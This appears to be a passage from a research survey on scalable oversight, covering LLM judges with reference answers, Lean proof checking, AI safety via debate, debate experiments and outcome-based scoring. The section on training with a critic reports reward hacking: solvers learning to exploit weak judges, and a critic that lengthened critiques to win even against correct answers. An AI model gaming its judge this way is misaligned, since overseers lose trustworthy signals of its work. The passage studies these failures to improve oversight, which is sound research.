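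A reference has to be right to be useful. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. GPT-4 wrote the MT-Bench references, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 they checked.

A model can write the reference answers if people confirm that they are correct. GPT-4o's confirmed answers raised kappa to 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written ones. This method does not work when people cannot check the work, because they cannot confirm the references either.

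The judges in this study date from 2024. Newer ones could answer more of the questions, but they would still be unreliable on questions too hard for them. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found the same leniency in three languages. Even a correct reference may not be enough, since *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges become unreliable when the reference contradicts what they learned in training.

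### Formal proof checking

Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem because they test each step of a proof against fixed rules and do not need a known answer to compare it with. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a way around a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on. According to Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, other programs can check its proofs independently, which reduces the risk from a fault in Lean's core.

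A proof checker also stays reliable when an AI system makes many attempts. A lenient AI judge will often accept at least one of several wrong answers, but Lean's core should reject every invalid proof, however many are submitted. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems with Lean code. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Readers would need that number to estimate how capable the model is, but they can check whether the ten proofs are valid without it.

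Someone must still confirm that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant, because a faulty statement can have a valid proof. For example, it is easy to prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. In real work, a statement's conditions can contradict each other, so that nothing meets them, and this is harder to notice when the definitions fill several files. Readers also need to check that the code does not assume extra axioms.

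Comparing two statements usually takes much less work than checking a proof, so Lean greatly reduces what people have to judge. An AI judge could help with the comparison, but people would then have to validate that judge. The mismatches that Xena found between OpenAI's papers and their code show that people cannot skip the comparison.

A larger limitation is that proof checkers cover only some of the work. Xena reports that about 45% of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with code that Lean can check. Somebody still has to read the arguments in the rest. In physics, a checker could confirm that a result follows from a set of equations, but not that the equations describe the world. A checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting, as the self-play system showed when it produced near-copies of known theorems.

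### Debate as a game

Debate could in principle cover any subject that people argue about. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through self-play in a zero-sum game with a judge weaker than the systems. Two copies of a system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information.

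The proposal builds on AlphaZero. A novice cannot tell whether one of its Go moves is good, but can watch two copies play to the end and count the score. In a debate, each objection serves as a countermove. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to assess the last point, without having to think of either argument.

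Irving and colleagues support the idea with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require. They replace the human with a judge that can do only a modest amount of computing, meaning an amount that grows no faster than a polynomial (a fixed power) of the question's length. What this judge can decide depends on the help it gets:

| What the judge receives | Questions it can settle |
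|---|---|
| The question alone | P: those it can answer by itself |
| An answer with supporting evidence | NP: those whose answers it can check |
| A perfectly played debate, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE: those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time |

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can let a judge catch a wrong answer without redoing the work. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a million. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A false total always loses if Bob picks a half with a wrong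 count each time, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test a single number.

This result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, can point to the wrong half only if he knows the right count. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that the honest side can win with limited computing power. Another difficulty is the *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of reasoning with an error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

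For ordinary questions, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The safety of equilibrium strategies in two-player games does not establish this claim. It means only that a well-trained debater will do well with a given judge. If that judge prefers confident nonsense, both debaters will learn to produce it, so researchers have to test whether honesty wins.

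### Experiments with debate

The 2018 paper included one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates in ordinary language. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed whether each quotation was real. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%:

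| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive raised the AI judge's accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. This fits the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell when an opponent is there to refute them. But lying may be especially hard in this setting because the opponent can quote the relevant line of the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) used the same collection of stories and found that judges also became more accurate when the debaters had trained through self-play.

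In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on maths, coding and logic questions, with the judge able to see everything the debaters saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had a smaller lead over consultancy than in the hidden-text experiments, and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

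Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps. One model solved a problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The comparison was with the same arrangement without a critic. Gains are in points on an F1 score out of 100:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from the critic |
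|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |

The critic helped most on logic puzzles, which the judges could rarely solve themselves. A critic can therefore partly make up for the weakness that Krumdick and colleagues found. The critic mainly lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairs.

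In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers can test for both conditions before they rely on a debate. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, so one round of criticism may be enough when the only purpose is to mark an answer.

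### Training with a critic

Debate faces a harder test when the judge's verdicts are used to train the debaters. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that models trained by self-play against judges without reference answers learned to exploit those judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a Google model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both solver and critic on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in these runs.

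Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more training steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers who cannot measure accuracy do not know when to stop training. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this.

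The critic exploited the judge as well. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem, including those where the solver was right. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error. They noticed the failure on problems with known answers. On work that nobody could check, a critic that always won might look as if it had found many mistakes.

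### Human and AI judges of the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who start with false beliefs. In five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different one of the two possible answers.

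Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Because 57.6% is not far above guessing, one person's verdict would not reliably show which answers are correct. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more heavily, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. AI judges also discussed the debates in panels. On panels of similar models, minorities that started with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. On diverse panels, the pattern was reversed. These results suggest that true arguments don't always win, and that the choice of judges matters as much as the choice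 of debaters.

A debate verdict shows that an answer withstood the objections that another AI system found and the judge could follow, but it does not rule out flaws that both debaters missed. To measure accuracy, researchers also had to use questions with known answers, so their experiments give only indirect evidence about work that no person can check.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can sometimes settle whether a judge was right. Whether a forecast comes true or an experiment replicates doesn't depend on what experts thought beforehand. AlphaZero also learned from outcomes, but it got one at the end of every game, while forecasts and replications can take much longer to produce a result.

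Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*:

score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the judge gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A judge that gives an experiment an 80% chance of replicating scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A single outcome shows little, because one in five well-judged 80% forecasts will fail, so the average has to cover many cases.

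Later results can show that human judgments were wrong. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 psychology studies that had passed peer review. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. Dreber and colleagues had let researchers bet on 41 of these replications before the results were known, and the market prices correctly predicted 71% of the outcomes. Researchers could test an AI judge the same way on new replications and score it without relying on anyone's opinion of the papers.

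Such tests are expensive. A project to replicate cancer experiments, which reported its results in 2021, took eight years and cost about $2 million. It completed 50 of 193 planned experiments, at about $40,000 each. If a judge is right 75% of the time, researchers would need about 290 outcomes to measure its accuracy to within five percentage points. At $40,000 each, those outcomes would cost more than $11 million.

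The delay is also a problem because developers replace AI models much faster than researchers replicate experiments. Developers can test a new judge on old work whose outcome is known, but that outcome may be in the judge's training data. The test is fair only if the results are unpublished or came out after the training data ends. Testing the judge on forecasts of next month's inflation avoids the long wait, but skill at those may not carry over to judging a ten-year research programme.

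Outcomes also exist only for work that somebody carries out. If a funder rejects proposals on an AI judge's advice, nobody learns which of them would have succeeded. Funding a small random sample of the rejected proposals would reveal some of the judge's mistakes.

The outcome must also match what people want from the work. An experiment that repeats something everyone already knows will almost always replicate, so a judge chosen for predicting replication could favour dull research. Funders could reduce this risk by also recording whether a result changed what other researchers did, although that takes longer to find out.
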